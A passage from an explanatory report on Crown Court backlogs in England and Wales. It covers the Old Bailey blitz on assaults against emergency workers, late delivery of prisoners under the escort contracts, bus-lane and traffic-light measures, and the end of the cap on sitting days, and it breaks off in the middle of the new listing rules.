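The 600 cases are 0.7 per cent of the 80,829 open in the Crown Court at the end of June 2026, and 2.2 per cent of the 27,837 it completed between April and June. The scheme matters more within London, where they make up about 3 per cent of the backlog. London's backlog grew by roughly 3,350 cases in 2025, so clearing 600 would cancel out a little over nine weeks of that growth.

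The court has 500 sitting days for 600 cases, an average of 0.83 days each. Whether that is enough depends on how many defendants plead guilty and how long the remaining trials last. The table assumes that a case without a trial takes a tenth of a day, as the sentencing hearings in Nottingham did, and that the court loses no days to ineffective trials.

| Average length of a trial | Trials that fit into 500 days | Cases that must end without a trial |
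|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 489 | 111 (19 per cent) |
| 2 days | 232 | 368 (61 per cent) |
| 3 days | 152 | 448 (75 per cent) |

In 2025, 44 per cent of listed Crown Court trials went ahead, 31 per cent cracked (the case ended without a trial) and the rest needed a new date. Excluding those that needed a new date, about four in ten ended without a trial. At that rate, the Old Bailey could clear all 600 cases only if trials averaged no more than about a day and a third.

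That is possible for a minor assault with two or three police witnesses, but a charge of wounding with intent will usually need longer. The normal rate is also slightly too low, because it leaves out defendants who change their plea before the trial date. The allocation looks tight but realistic, provided most cases are minor.

If the blitz cleared 600 cases in 500 sitting days, it would complete only about 85 more than judges would have completed on an ordinary mix of work. In 2025 the Crown Court completed 114,490 cases with a limit of roughly 111,000 sitting days, or slightly more than one case a day. At that rate, judges would complete about 515 cases in 500 days. Part of the difference would come from choosing easier cases than average for the blitz.

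If the courts would not otherwise have sat the 500 days, the whole 600 is a gain, but more of it comes from the extra days than from the method. The ministry told the BBC that blitz courts were meant to make the best use of "already-funded and available" courtrooms, judges and sitting days, which suggests that at least some of the time is not additional. The best measure of the method would be the difference between the days these cases use at the Old Bailey and the days they would have used at their own courts. The ministry could estimate that difference by comparing these cases with similar ones outside London.

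New cases will also keep arriving. Lammy said London had more than 2,000 cases of assault on emergency workers in the previous year, according to the New Law Journal's *Fast lanes, J-AI & strategic listing to speed up justice* (2026). That total probably includes cases that finished in the magistrates' courts. But if three in ten reached the Crown Court, they would replace the 600 within a year, and the queue cleared by a single blitz would build up again.

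### Barristers, other victims and the pressure to plead

The availability of barristers is the most obvious practical limit. A barrister who agreed to defend a case listed for 2028 may be in another trial on the new date, in which case the client will meet a replacement shortly before the hearing. The Bar Council told Leveson that there were no longer enough barristers to cover the Crown Court's work, and the lack of an advocate was already a common cause of ineffective trials. The Greater Manchester Crown Courts (2026) issued a practice protocol partly to reduce disruption when advocates have hearings in more than one court.

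Concentrating cases can both cause and ease this problem. If several trials are held in the same room in the same week, one barrister can act in more than one of them and travel less. Most assaults on emergency workers are also simple enough for a fairly junior barrister. The scheme would still need to give several weeks' notice, which some firms with cases in April cannot have had. The courts service should already know how many trials the Old Bailey has had to postpone for lack of an advocate, which would show how serious the problem is.

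Other victims may also lose out. Many people in London have waited longer for trials over more serious crimes, and a judge who spends a year on assaults against police officers is not hearing those cases. Under national rules in force since October, courts are supposed to prioritise cases by the human impact of delay, which is hard to reconcile with moving a whole category of offence forward regardless of who is involved.

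Lammy replied that ending the cap on sitting days would let judges run blitz courts more often. The Bar Council had estimated that up to a fifth of Crown Court rooms were empty on any given day, so there was space, but judges and barristers were still scarce.

Each case moved to the Old Bailey frees a trial date at its original court. If a trial due at another London court in 2028 finishes at the Old Bailey in 2026, the original court can give the 2028 date to someone who would otherwise have waited until 2029. Victims of other crimes could therefore benefit, but only if staff reuse the dates promptly.

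Early pleas also carry a risk of injustice, because some innocent people might plead guilty under pressure. A defendant in a blitz court may have a new barrister, little time to prepare, and a sense that the court expects him to plead guilty like the person before him. A similar concern led the Judiciary of England and Wales to reject one of Leveson's proposals in July. Judges can tell a defendant the maximum sentence to expect after a guilty plea, which lawyers call a Goodyear indication, but only if the defence asks. Leveson wanted judges to give one in almost every case, but the judiciary decided that the risk of undue pressure on defendants outweighed the benefits.

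An early trial date puts less pressure on a defendant to plead guilty than an unrequested offer from the judge. Defendants in a blitz court can still have a jury trial, and will get one sooner. Delay also creates pressure, especially for people in custody, who may plead guilty because their likely sentence is shorter than the wait for trial. A trial date in 2030 is itself a threat to justice when the offence has a maximum sentence of two years.

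The ministry's chosen measure of success, a rise in guilty pleas, cannot show whether guilty people are admitting their offences sooner or innocent people are giving up. To find out, someone would have to examine a sample of cases, including how much time each defendant had with a lawyer and how strong the evidence was.

The Criminal Bar Association responded coolly to the expansion, warning that there were no shortcuts to a properly functioning system. Its chair, Riel Karmy-Jones, told the BBC that several Crown Courts had cut their backlogs substantially without restricting jury trials. Both positions are compatible with supporting a well-run blitz, which reduces delay and keeps the jury.

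### The argument over the offence itself

The Assaults on Emergency Workers (Offences) Act 2018 created a separate offence of assaulting a police officer, prison officer, firefighter, health worker or other emergency worker who is doing their job. It doubled the maximum sentence for common assault on such a worker from six months to a year. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 doubled it again to two years.

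Either a magistrates' court or the Crown Court can try the offence of assaulting an emergency worker. *Assaults against emergency workers*, from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, explains how this helped to create the queue. Many of the cases went to the Crown Court unnecessarily, usually because the defendant chose a jury trial. Earlier CPS guidance had made the problem worse by stopping prosecutors from using a charge that only magistrates can try if the emergency-worker offence was available.

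The CPS changed that guidance, probably in July 2025. Prosecutors can now choose a lesser charge for a minor assault and keep the case in the magistrates' court. The guidance also encourages them to use heavier charges, such as grievous bodily harm, for serious attacks. The CPS cited Ministry of Justice data showing that the lesser charges could bring equally severe punishment on average.

Two examples the CPS published fit that finding. A prisoner who punched an officer and gave him a nosebleed got four months in prison. A woman who kicked one police officer and threatened another got a community order, which also covered being drunk in charge of a child. Both sentences were well within the magistrates' powers. Judge Auty made a similar complaint in Nottingham, saying magistrates could have dealt with some of the cases before him.

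The day after the announcement, the charity Revolving Doors, which works with people who have experience of the criminal justice system, objected to London's choice of offence. It was concerned that police arrest and prosecute people for lashing out during a mental health crisis, when they need medical help. It argued that if courts needed a blitz to get through these cases, prosecutors might be overusing the offence. It also complained that official data group offences too broadly to show how many defendants were in crisis at the time.

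Revolving Doors illustrated the problem with the story of a woman it called L, who had suffered abuse at home. After a fight with another woman at a pub, L hit out at a police officer who had put a hand on her shoulder, thinking it was the other woman. She apologised at once but got her first conviction, at about 21, and had to abandon her plan to become a social worker. L's account is undated, so her conviction may have been under an older law on assaulting the police.

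Another charity, Transform Justice, reached similar conclusions in research described in The Justice Gap's *Will harsher sanctions reduce assaults on police and NHS workers?*. Defence lawyers estimated that as many as 80 per cent of the defendants they represented had a mental health condition, a cognitive impairment or a condition such as autism. They said the CPS took a particularly hard line on this offence, even in minor cases where the defendant's condition had clearly contributed.

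The 80 per cent figure is an upper estimate from lawyers' own experience, not a count, and it combines very different conditions. The true share could be much lower and still affect how courts handle the cases.

Transform Justice also doubted that tougher sentences protect emergency workers. The government's impact assessment for the increase had described the evidence for deterrence as "weak and mixed", and assaults had risen since the maximum sentence went up. The charity cited an analysis of thousands of police records, which found that officers were more likely to be assaulted when they had used force, and that they used force more often on people with a mental health condition. Officers use force most in situations that are already violent, so this does not prove that force provokes assaults. Transform Justice wanted better training in calming people down, better support from employers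 after an assault, and more use of treatment or restorative justice instead of prosecution.

Emergency workers have a strong case on the other side. Ambulance services across the United Kingdom recorded 22,536 incidents of violence, aggression and abuse against their staff in 2024–25, almost 15 per cent more than the year before. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, insisted that assault is not just a hazard of the job. A nurse or constable who was attacked in 2024 and has a trial date in 2030 suffers from the backlog as much as any other victim.

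The size of the queue is also weak evidence that prosecutors overuse the offence. The old charging rules, defendants' preference for juries and years of delay would have created a backlog of hundreds of cases even if every prosecution had been justified.

The blitz could help some of the defendants the charities worry about. Prosecutors must consider whether a case is in the public interest as well as whether they can win it, and many of the files they review for the Old Bailey predate the 2025 guidance. The police may not have known about a defendant's mental health when they charged him, and the review gives prosecutors a chance to drop the case or reduce the charge.

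But speed could also work against these defendants. A lawyer may need weeks to get a psychiatric report, and may not have it in time if the court sets a new trial date at short notice. The court would then have to postpone the trial or go ahead without it. The scheme's designers could avoid this by identifying such cases at the start and excluding them until the reports are ready.

Fewer new cases of assault on emergency workers should reach the Crown Court. The CPS guidance already keeps some of them with the magistrates, and the Courts and Tribunals Bill would go further by ending the defendant's right to choose a jury for this offence. The Ministry of Justice presents this change as a way to stop people accused of minor crimes from gaming the system. If the Bill passes, magistrates will keep most minor cases whatever the defendant prefers. The Old Bailey could then clear its 600 cases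 without another backlog of the same size building up. The Bill could also help prevent new backlogs of drug possession and commercial burglary cases, since defendants can choose a jury for those offences too.

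## Getting prisoners to court on time, including by bus lane

Bringing a trial forward doesn't help if the defendant is still in a prison van when the judge is ready to start. Lammy accepted Leveson's recommendation 129, which was to let the vans use bus lanes. This is cheap and would probably help a little, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much court time is lost to traffic. Most of the delays that drivers, inspectors and barristers describe happen at the prison, on detours or inside the court building.

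### From the prison cell to the dock

The afternoon before a hearing, the court sends its final list to the "aligned" prison, the one that normally serves it, preferably by 3.30pm. According to HM Prison and Probation Service's *Court room operations*, part of a guide to the transport contracts, the prison then books each journey on a shared computer system and alerts any other prison holding someone on the list. The contractor plans its routes overnight. If the court changes the list in the evening, a prisoner may have no place on a van the next morning.

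The prison then has to find its prisoners and hand them over. In *From Cell to Court*, a podcast from the courts agency HMCTS, a driver described waiting two or three hours for four or five people. Some prisons stop all movement while staff transfer a high-security prisoner. The driver's longest wait was nearly four hours at Strangeways in Manchester, where staff counted the prisoners seven times. The driver said such waits were not the norm.

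A van may stop at several courts on one trip. *Broken Journeys, Broken System* (2025), a report by the Lay Observers, who independently monitor court custody, describes a prisoner due at Guildford Crown Court, about 50 minutes from Wandsworth prison. The van went to Kingston first, which added nearly two hours, and the court had to cancel his hearing.

Overcrowding makes the journeys longer. When the aligned prison is full, prisoners go wherever there is space and travel to court from there. About 16 per cent of moves to court start from a non-aligned prison, according to the Ministry of Justice's *LO 2024 25 annual report ministerial response* (2025). GEOAmey's manager for the Manchester area said in the podcast that his vans were still bringing people from Birmingham, Yorkshire and the north-east.

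Delays also occur at the court itself. Inspectors who visited London's magistrates' courts in late 2025 found people waiting in cold vans because several vans had arrived together or because staff dealt with prisoners' property first, according to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Report on an inspection visit to court custody facilities*. Manchester Magistrates' Court has 46 cells and expected about 50 people on the day HMCTS recorded its podcast. One Crown Court in the Midlands received no prisoners for a whole day because its cells had just been painted and custody staff refused to work in the fumes. A barrister said this affected about ten courtrooms.

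Finally, prisoners need an escort from the cells to the dock. The Criminal Bar Association's *CBA Response to the Independent Review of Criminal Courts* (2025) describes "dock failure", when courts such as the Old Bailey have too few officers to bring defendants up. Leveson explained that the officers in the dock also work on the vans, so one late van can leave other courtrooms short of staff. Work in the cells can also delay the vans. In May 2025, five people waited until 2.10pm for a lift from a police station 20 minutes away while van crews helped in the cells at Portsmouth magistrates' court.

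Prisoners can also arrive on time for a hearing but too late to speak to their barrister first. Lawyers need to take instructions before a hearing, especially if the client has learning difficulties or needs an interpreter. If the van arrives at 9.55am for a 10am start, either the lawyer takes instructions in court time or the defendant goes into the hearing without having spoken to a lawyer.

### The contracts and what counts as late

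Two companies take prisoners to court under the Prisoner Escort and Custody Services (PECS) contracts. GEOAmey covers the north of England, the Midlands and Wales, and Serco covers the south. Kirsty Brimelow (2026), chair of the Bar Council, writes in *Justice doing time* that the ten-year contracts began in August 2020 and are worth £632 million for GEOAmey and £745 million for Serco. A team in HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), the agency that runs most prisons, manages both contracts.

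Leveson found that the companies' PECS journeys rose from about 430,000 in the year to August 2021 to about 630,000 in the year to August 2024, the Law Gazette reported. Part of the increase was recovery from the pandemic. But the GEOAmey manager said the contract had assumed that video links would reduce the number of journeys, and that his 7,300 moves in the previous month were well above the contractual level.

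A late arrival counts as a contract failure only after several steps. Court staff should send HMPPS a "court exception report" within 72 hours, recording the delay in units of 15 minutes. HMPPS passes it to the contractor, which can reply that the cause was outside its control. If the prison was at fault, HMPPS accepts the reply and the contractor pays nothing. If HMPPS thinks the contractor was responsible, a contract manager checks the times of the journey, and a management board settles any remaining dispute.

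The penalty for a proven failure is over £600 for every 15 minutes of delay in the Crown Court and £375 in the magistrates' courts. At that rate, a five-hour delay in a Crown Court trial would cost the contractor about £12,000. The ministry refuses to publish the total, which it says is commercially sensitive.

These rules leave out many delays that lawyers would call lateness. HMPPS defines lost court time as time when a courtroom has no other suitable case to hear. A judge who fills the gap with a short hearing may have nothing to report, even though a jury is still waiting for the trial. Lawyers told the Law Gazette that court staff rarely file the reports because so little happens afterwards. The contractors are also supposed to report their own delays, which should catch some of the missing cases.

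The contract sets generous deadlines for bringing people from police cells. If the police book a journey between 4am and 8am, the contractor has until 10.59am to collect the person, plus driving time. A defendant who reaches a magistrates' court at 11.30am can therefore be on time under the contract, even if their solicitor has been there since 9am. One solicitor told the Gazette that overnight prisoners in Wales routinely arrived at 11.30am or noon.

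It is less clear how the contract treats long journeys from non-aligned prisons. Richard Miller of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, understood that late arrivals from these prisons did not count. The HMPPS guide includes no such blanket exemption, but a contractor could presumably argue that the distance was outside its control.

### How often prisoners arrive late

The ministry says its contractors bring more than 99.8 per cent of prisoners to court on time. Between December 2024 and November 2025 they delivered 343,628 people and had 273 failures under the contract, or about one for every 1,260 people. The ministry told the Gazette that prisoner transfers were "not driving significant delays in the Crown court".

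Barristers had such a different impression that the Bar Council began collecting its own evidence. From February 2026 it asked barristers to fill in a short form whenever a prisoner arrived late. The results are in its *Barristers' observations on the late delivery of prisoners to court*, and the table compares them with the other main sources.

| Source | What it found | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
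| Contract data | 273 failures in the year to November 2025 | Delays caused by prisons, police or courts |
| Court statistics, from Sackman | 176 ineffective trials in the Crown Court and 885 in magistrates' courts in 2025 | Late starts, and hearings other than trials |
| Lay Observers | 186 missed court appearances in 2024, up 151 per cent on 2019 | Shorter delays |
| Bar Council | 213 reports from 69 courts in four months | Anything a barrister did not report |
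| HM Inspectorate of Prisons | "Many" late arrivals at London magistrates' courts | Any count, and the Crown Court |

The Lay Observers took the figure of 186 cases from the Institute for Fiscal Studies' analysis of why trials were ineffective, so it belongs to the same series as the ministry's 176 for 2025. If the 151 per cent increase refers to the number of cases, there were about 74 in 2019. The problem has grown a lot since 2019 but levelled off in 2025, and it still explains only about 2 per cent of ineffective Crown Court trials.

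The ministry's figures are hard to reconcile. The courts recorded 1,061 trials in 2025 that failed because PECS did not produce the defendant. Sackman (2026), in *Prisoner Escorts*, one of three written answers under that heading, reported 294 delays in England that year for which the contractors were responsible. Wales is too small to account for the difference. Court staff probably record any missing prisoner as a PECS failure, even if the prison never handed the prisoner over. If so, the lower figure may be an accurate measure of the contractors' performance, but it does not show how often courts have to wait.

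Barristers' reports suggest the same. The contractual rate would have meant roughly 90 failures in the 17 weeks of the survey, and barristers voluntarily reported more than twice that number. However, some of the delays they reported were the prison's fault, and two barristers in a case may both have reported the same delay.

The survey does not show that lateness is routine. The contractors probably delivered about 110,000 people to court in those 17 weeks, so 213 reports would be 0.2 per cent of them. The Bar Council also accepts that angry barristers were more likely to take part. Its general survey of the profession in April 2025 is better evidence of how widespread the problem is. In that survey, 22 per cent of respondents said prisoner transport had caused them problems in the previous three months.

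In 24 per cent of the reports, the delay was five hours or more, and in another 34 per cent it was between two and four hours. A barrister in a five-week trial said the five defendants had never all arrived on time, which wasted at least an hour a day. Trials with several defendants are especially prone to delay because the judge has to wait for the last one to arrive. If each of five defendants is on time on 95 days out of 100, independently of the others, all five will be on time on only about 77.

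Late starts like these hardly affect the official figures, since the trial still goes ahead. But they could waste more time than the 176 trials that failed. If late prisoners delayed every Crown Court courtroom by ten minutes of a five-hour day, the lost time would add up to about 3,700 of the year's roughly 111,000 sitting days. The ministry does not publish the length of delays, so the true average could be much lower or higher.

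The Northern Circuit, the barristers' association for the north-west, published a notice that asked for lawyers' experiences of late transport and called the 99.8 per cent figure inconsistent with other accounts. HMPPS has checked its data for 15 courts served by Birmingham and Preston prisons but has kept the findings confidential. In summer 2026 it was also working with the Bar Council to compare individual reports with the contractors' records.

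### How much of the delay is traffic

None of these sources gives a figure for delays caused by traffic. Leveson gave traffic as one of many reasons for late arrivals, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *135 recommendations in second Leveson report*. Serco lists traffic incidents and long waits at prisons and police stations among the causes outside its control. Sackman told MPs that traffic regularly causes delays in London.

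Other accounts of late arrivals do not mention traffic. The London inspectors heard about delays in prisons and police stations, smaller vehicles, multiple collections and indirect routes. In 31 per cent of the Bar Council's reports, nobody had given the barrister a reason. In the rest, the usual reasons were that the van had left the prison late or had another delivery to make first, that the prisoner had supposedly refused to come, or that the prison had not received an order to produce him.

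A barrister waiting in a courtroom can't easily know what the roads were like. A van that leaves prison an hour late may also run into heavier traffic, so congestion could add to a delay that had another cause. Still, if traffic were the main cause, there would probably be more reports of it.

HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) could probably use data it already has to see how much of the delay arises on the road, by comparing planned with actual driving times. Its contractors log when each van reaches the prison gate, when staff hand over each prisoner and when the van leaves. HMPPS's *PECS Enhanced Reporting* describes monthly reports that include turnaround times at prisons and the average time between a defendant's arrival in the court's cells and appearance in the dock. The reports currently go to a distribution list within the justice system.

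### How a council opens a bus lane to prison vans

The authority responsible for a road gives a bus lane legal force by making a traffic regulation order, normally under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. The order sets which vehicles may use the lane and when. Many councils also allow taxis and bicycles, and orders usually exempt emergency vehicles. A contractor's prison van is not an emergency vehicle, so its driver risks a penalty for using the lane without permission.

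Some orders already allow "authorised vehicles" or permit holders, in which case the council may only have to add the vans to its list. Otherwise it has to change the order, which means consulting bodies such as the police, publishing a notice and giving the public at least 21 days to object. Or it can make an experimental order for up to 18 months and consider objections while the scheme is running. The signs have to match the order. Where cameras enforce the lane, the council also needs the vans' registration numbers so that it doesn't fine the contractor for using it.

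Councils make these decisions because they manage the local roads and answer to the people who use them. Extra vehicles make a bus lane work less well, and a council that admits prison vans may find it harder to refuse coaches or delivery firms. Contractors need permission from every authority along a route. In London, Transport for London (TfL) controls the main roads and the boroughs control most of the others.

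The objection about congestion is weak for prison vans. PECS takes an average of at most about 1,400 people per working day to courts across England and Wales, often several to a van. Even a busy city would have only a few extra vehicles in its bus lanes, mostly early in the morning and later in the day when the vans return.

Asked by an MP which councils would join Manchester, Salford, Bristol and Nottingham in letting the vans use bus lanes, Sackman said on 9 March 2026 that the government was talking to councils across the country, but she named none. She did not give a start date for any of the four schemes or say how much time they had saved. This is a missed opportunity, because the contractors' logs should make it fairly easy to compare journeys before and after the schemes began.

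In the Bar Council's survey, barristers reported 15 delays at Crown Courts in three of the four cities: seven in Manchester, five in Nottingham and three in Bristol. This shows that the bus lanes have not solved the problem, but there might have been more delays without them, and the numbers are too small for a comparison with other cities.

### Traffic lights in London and the promised oversight

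London's pilot involves traffic lights instead of bus lanes. Sackman said TfL would adjust about 300 lights on three routes so that prison vans were more likely to get a green light. In February, Lammy had described equipment that would turn the lights green, which suggests a different method.

With retiming, engineers change the lights' fixed schedule so that traffic moving at a typical speed gets several greens in a row. All vehicles on the route benefit, while those on side roads may wait longer. With equipment on the vans, the lights would detect an approaching van and extend the green or bring it forward. This would disturb other traffic less, since the timing would change only when a van was approaching. Sackman's description fits retiming better but does not rule out equipment on the vans.

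If the 300 lights are split evenly among the three routes, a van that passes all 100 on its route and saves three seconds at each would finish its journey five minutes sooner. To find out whether vans do save time, TfL would have to compare those on the three routes with vans elsewhere, because London's traffic changes from month to month for many other reasons.

The promised guidance on bus lanes can't compel councils to act, but it could save each one from working out the legal steps alone. Standard wording for orders and permits would also help contractors whose routes cross several council areas.

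The oversight body may matter more than either traffic measure because it covers the whole journey from cell to dock. HMPPS manages the transport contracts and also runs most of the prisons where the vans wait. A contractor can therefore escape a penalty by blaming one of HMPPS's own prisons, which faces no comparable penalty. A body chaired by the ministers for courts and prisons could set targets for handover times as well as arrival times.

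On 30 March Sackman was still setting up the oversight body. A month later Jo Farrar, the ministry's most senior official, told the Justice Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that the government would respond in detail to Part 2 of Leveson's review later in the year. The government replied to all his recommendations in October. It is unclear how far the London pilot, the guidance and the oversight body had progressed by December 2026, or whether any more councils had opened their bus lanes.

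### What eight minutes would change in the courtroom

In an invented example, a van takes four prisoners to a Crown Court that starts at 10am. The drive normally takes 50 minutes in heavy traffic, or 42 with a bus lane. Unloading, searching and booking in the prisoners takes another 20 minutes.

| What happens that morning | Ready without the bus lane | Ready with it | Court time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
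| The van leaves at 8.30am | 9.40am | 9.32am | None |
| The van leaves at 8.55am | 10.05am | 9.57am | 5 minutes |
| The prison holds up the van until 10.50am | 12 noon | 11.52am | 8 minutes |
| The van leaves at 8.30am, but no dock officer is free until 10.30am | 10.30am | 10.30am | None |

On the first morning, the prisoners get eight more minutes with their lawyers, which is useful even though the court would have started on time anyway. On the second, the bus lane prevents a late start. That saves 20 minutes of court time in total if the four prisoners have cases in four different courtrooms, but only five if they are defendants in the same trial.

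On the third morning, the court still loses almost two hours, and a judge who would have postponed the trial at noon would probably postpone it at 11.52am. The contractor would not pay a penalty, because the prison caused the delay. On the fourth, the faster journey makes no difference unless the van's crew can use the eight minutes to fill the gap in the dock.

Bus lanes will therefore help mainly with short delays, which rarely make a trial ineffective. In 2025, 176 Crown Court trials failed because PECS did not produce the defendant. Even if bus lanes and every other measure together had prevented all of them, the ineffective rate would have fallen by only about 0.6 percentage points, from 25 per cent.

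The Law Gazette reported that Leveson's aim was to make journeys more reliable, which may matter more than the average time saved. A contractor that cannot predict whether a drive will take 40 minutes or 70 must either send the van early, which means waking prisoners earlier and using staff for longer, or accept that it will sometimes be late. A bus lane makes the driving time more predictable, but it does not affect the wait at the prison, which is even harder to predict.

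### Fewer journeys

Leveson thought the fundamental problem was the number of journeys, and one of his proposals was to hold more preliminary hearings by video. According to HMPPS's guide, the law allows video links from prison for any suitable hearing except a trial, including sentencing. A prisoner who appears by video does not need a van, a court cell or an escort to the dock, which avoids every delay in the table. The "remote first" guidance that the judiciary was preparing in February would also encourage video hearings.

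Some current journeys are hard to defend. The Lay Observers describe a disabled man in Thameside prison in London who was due to appear by video at Portsmouth Magistrates' Court. Staff drove him for five hours to Portsmouth Crown Court to use the video link there, rather than connecting him from the prison. He had a seizure in the courtroom and went to hospital. In another case, a woman got back to her prison more than ten and a half hours after leaving for a short hearing in Burnley that she did not have to attend.

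The largest saving might come from cutting journeys from police cells. Graham Blair of Serco told an event at the Old Bailey that the company makes 6,000 journeys a month from police stations to court, and that courts then release 70 per cent of the people Serco brings. Leveson put the figure for the north of England and Wales at about 62 per cent. Blair proposed that PECS staff run video hearings in police stations, or in "video vans" parked outside, so that only people the court kept in custody would have to travel.

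By Serco's figures, this would remove about 50,000 journeys a year, or 8 per cent of the national total for 2023–24. It would free crews for the Crown Court and spare many people a day in a van and a cell. Serco has a commercial interest in the idea. Blair acknowledged the objection that PECS officers have no authority to use their powers in police stations, but said the company had provided the service in some of them during the pandemic and had successfully tested a video van about ten years ago.

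Video can also disadvantage defendants, because a lawyer may not notice on a screen that someone arrested the night before is drunk, ill or frightened. Prisons need enough video rooms, and enough staff to bring people to them, or prisoners will be late for video hearings too. Trials, where a late defendant holds up a jury and witnesses, would still take place in person, so video can help them only by freeing up vans and officers.

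### Tougher contracts

The complaints have continued despite higher targets. In 2015, Leveson criticised contracts that required only 90 per cent of prisoners to be ready on time (Gibbs, 2015, *Radical ideas from Leveson*). The contractors now report more than 99 per cent. Some of that improvement may be real, but a higher target for the contractors cannot speed up the handover at a prison.

Larger fines would have the same limitation. If each of the 273 failures in the year to November 2025 had lasted an hour and been fined at the Crown Court rate, the contractors would have paid roughly £650,000, or half a per cent of the service's £138 million annual cost. Doubled fines would still be small, and the companies could allow for them in their bids. They would be most effective as a threat where the contractor controls the cause, such as when it fails to staff a dock.

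Staffing is a better target for the contract. In London, inspectors found that Serco was working hard to recruit and keep staff but that long delays in vetting made this difficult. When the GMB union surveyed Serco's PECS staff in the East of England in April 2026, 93 per cent of respondents said there were too few staff and vans, and 87 per cent were looking for another job. The union wants the government to take the work back in-house, so its survey is not neutral, but the inspectors and the Lay Observers also found shortages. A contract could set separate minimum crews for vans and docks, so that the company could not fill a gap in one by taking staff from the other.

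Brimelow wants barristers to help shape the next contracts and the ministry to publish the penalties it collects. Publishing the length and cause of every late arrival at the dock, whoever was to blame, would be more useful. The contracts could also require that prisoners arrive early enough to see their lawyers, for example 45 minutes before the hearing. That would cost more, since vans would have to leave earlier, and it would work only if the prisons agreed to open their gates in time. The present contracts end in 2030, so the ministry will have to decide on terms like these before it invites new bids.

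## Scheduling rules, case co-ordinators and unlimited sitting days

In February Lammy promised to fund every day the Crown Court could sit, and in July judges published the first national rules for prioritising cases. The funding will probably add only about 2 per cent more sitting days, because the court was already using nearly all the days the ministry would fund. The rules could change who waits longest, but that will take years because they leave existing trial dates in place.

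### What lifting the cap changed

Under the cap that ended in April 2026, HMCTS divided a fixed number of sitting days between regions. A court that had used its share had to leave courtrooms empty, even if a judge and the lawyers were available. The ministry now funds any sitting day for which a court has the people and a room.

The figures below come mainly from HMCTS's *Criminal courts* (2026), the New Law Journal and *Crown Court* (Sackman, 2026), one of several written answers under that heading.

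| Year | Days sat | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Just under 82,000 | Capped |
| 2023–24 | About 107,700 | None |
| 2024–25 | 107,771 | 105,000 at first, then evidently more |
| 2025–26 | 110,647 | 111,250 or 112,250 |
| 2026–27 | 113,000 expected | None |

Ministers gave two figures for the last limit on sitting days. An answer in Parallel Parliament's *Crown Court* put it at 111,250, after the Lord Chancellor had added 1,250 days during the year. In February 2026 Sackman told MPs it was 112,250. The court sat for 110,647 days, about 600 below the first figure and 1,600 below the second, so nationally the cap barely restricted sittings. At recent rates, sitting for 113,000 days would mean about 2,400 more completed cases a year, or 3 per cent of the backlog. The backlog grew in 2023–24 even though there was no cap.

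The barristers who campaigned against the cap have a better case than it appears from these totals. A national limit can stop one court from sitting while another has days it cannot use. Managers who hear about extra days halfway through the year also have little time to find judges and staff for them. A promise of unlimited sitting days, made before the year starts, removes both problems.

In a June answer, Sackman said the Crown Court sat for 9,019 days in April 2026, the first month without a cap. That was 3 per cent more than in April 2025 but fewer than the 9,571 in April 2024. Part of the gap with 2024 is due to Easter, which left April 2026 with one fewer working day. The court averaged 451 sittings per working day in April 2026, compared with 438 in April 2025 and 456 in April 2024. A single month with a holiday in it is weak evidence of the effect of removing the cap, and no count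 for later months seems to be public.

Courts also complete fewer cases per sitting day than they used to. Sitting days rose by 35 per cent between 2019–20 and 2025–26, while completed cases rose by only about 18 per cent between the calendar years 2019 and 2025. Longer and more complex cases account for some of the difference.

Lammy (2026) set out the whole funding settlement in a separate written statement on 24 February. Courts and tribunals get £2,785 million in 2026–27, with £2,498 million for running costs and £287 million for capital spending, such as buildings and equipment. Before inflation, the total is nearly 10 per cent higher than the previous year's £2,538 million. The settlement covers every court and tribunal, and the statement does not give the Crown Court's share.

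The magistrates' courts gain far more days than the Crown Court. Their allocation rises from 114,000 to 125,800, with a target of 131,000 in 2028–29 and money for up to 140,000 if the courts can use it. The increase fits the government's plan to keep more cases in the magistrates' courts.

Solicitor News' *Crown Courts unleashed under record £2.785billion funding deal* (2026) calls the settlement a three-year deal, which is only partly right. The formal agreement covers 2026–27, and Lammy's statement lifts the cap on Crown Court sitting days for that year. He also made funding commitments up to 2028–29, which should help HMCTS recruit. A later Lord Chancellor could still bring the cap back.

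### What limits sittings now

Courtrooms are not the tightest constraint, though fewer are spare than critics sometimes imply. The Crown Court has just over 500 courtrooms in 84 buildings. On working days from 13 to 30 April 2026, after the Easter break, an average of 49 usable rooms, about a tenth, were empty. The Bar Council estimates that up to a fifth are empty, but its figure may include rooms that were out of action, which the ministry's figure excludes.

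If courts had filled all 49 rooms every working day, they would have gained about 12,000 sitting days a year. That would have raised the expected total from 113,000 to 125,000, still well below the 139,000 the ministry thinks it will need by the end of the decade. Sackman argued that courts also need some slack for trials that overrun and rooms that close suddenly.

Cedar News' *Hundreds of hearing days lost at 'leaky' crown court* (2026), a repost of a BBC report, describes repeated courtroom closures at Nottingham Crown Court, which also runs the sentencing blitzes. The Criminal Bar Association calls the Crown Court estate "literally crumbling". Unlimited sitting days do not help when leaks close courtrooms, and the £287 million for capital has to cover every kind of court.

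Court staff and lawyers are harder to find than courtrooms. In *Government lifts cap on crown court sitting days to tackle backlogs* (2026), the Law Society's president, Mark Evans, welcomed the end of the cap but said it would work only with enough judges, court staff, prosecutors and defence lawyers. The government has promised an extra £92 million a year for criminal legal aid solicitors and up to £34 million for advocates. It will also match private funding for pupillages, the training places that new barristers need. These measures may well help, but a barrister who starts training in 2026 will not be defending serious cases for several years. Hilborne (2026) reports in *Government to work with profession in reshaping criminal law market* that in October the government also agreed to work with lawyers on the best operating model for the criminal legal aid market.

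Leveson suggested sending more district judges from the magistrates' courts to sit in the Crown Court. In its July response, the Judiciary of England and Wales supported this in principle but pointed out that the magistrates' courts also have large backlogs. Leveson also asked the courts to consider a longer sitting day in the proposed judge-only division. The judges were not persuaded that this was feasible or that it would reduce the backlog, and the government has since dropped most of that division. A longer day would also have required more work from the same lawyers and staff.

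### How judges now rank cases

The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026) sets out the national rules. A working group under Lord Justice Edis, a Court of Appeal judge, drafted it, and the Lady Chief Justice issued it on 6 July. It took effect on 1 October and replaced every court's own listing practices. Like all practice directions, it binds courts and lawyers.

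Its central principle is "the human impact of delay". A judge deciding how soon to hear a case must consider what waiting will do to the people in it and to the fairness of the trial. The main factors are:

- the seriousness of the offence
- whether the defendant is in custody
- whether anyone involved is a child or otherwise vulnerable
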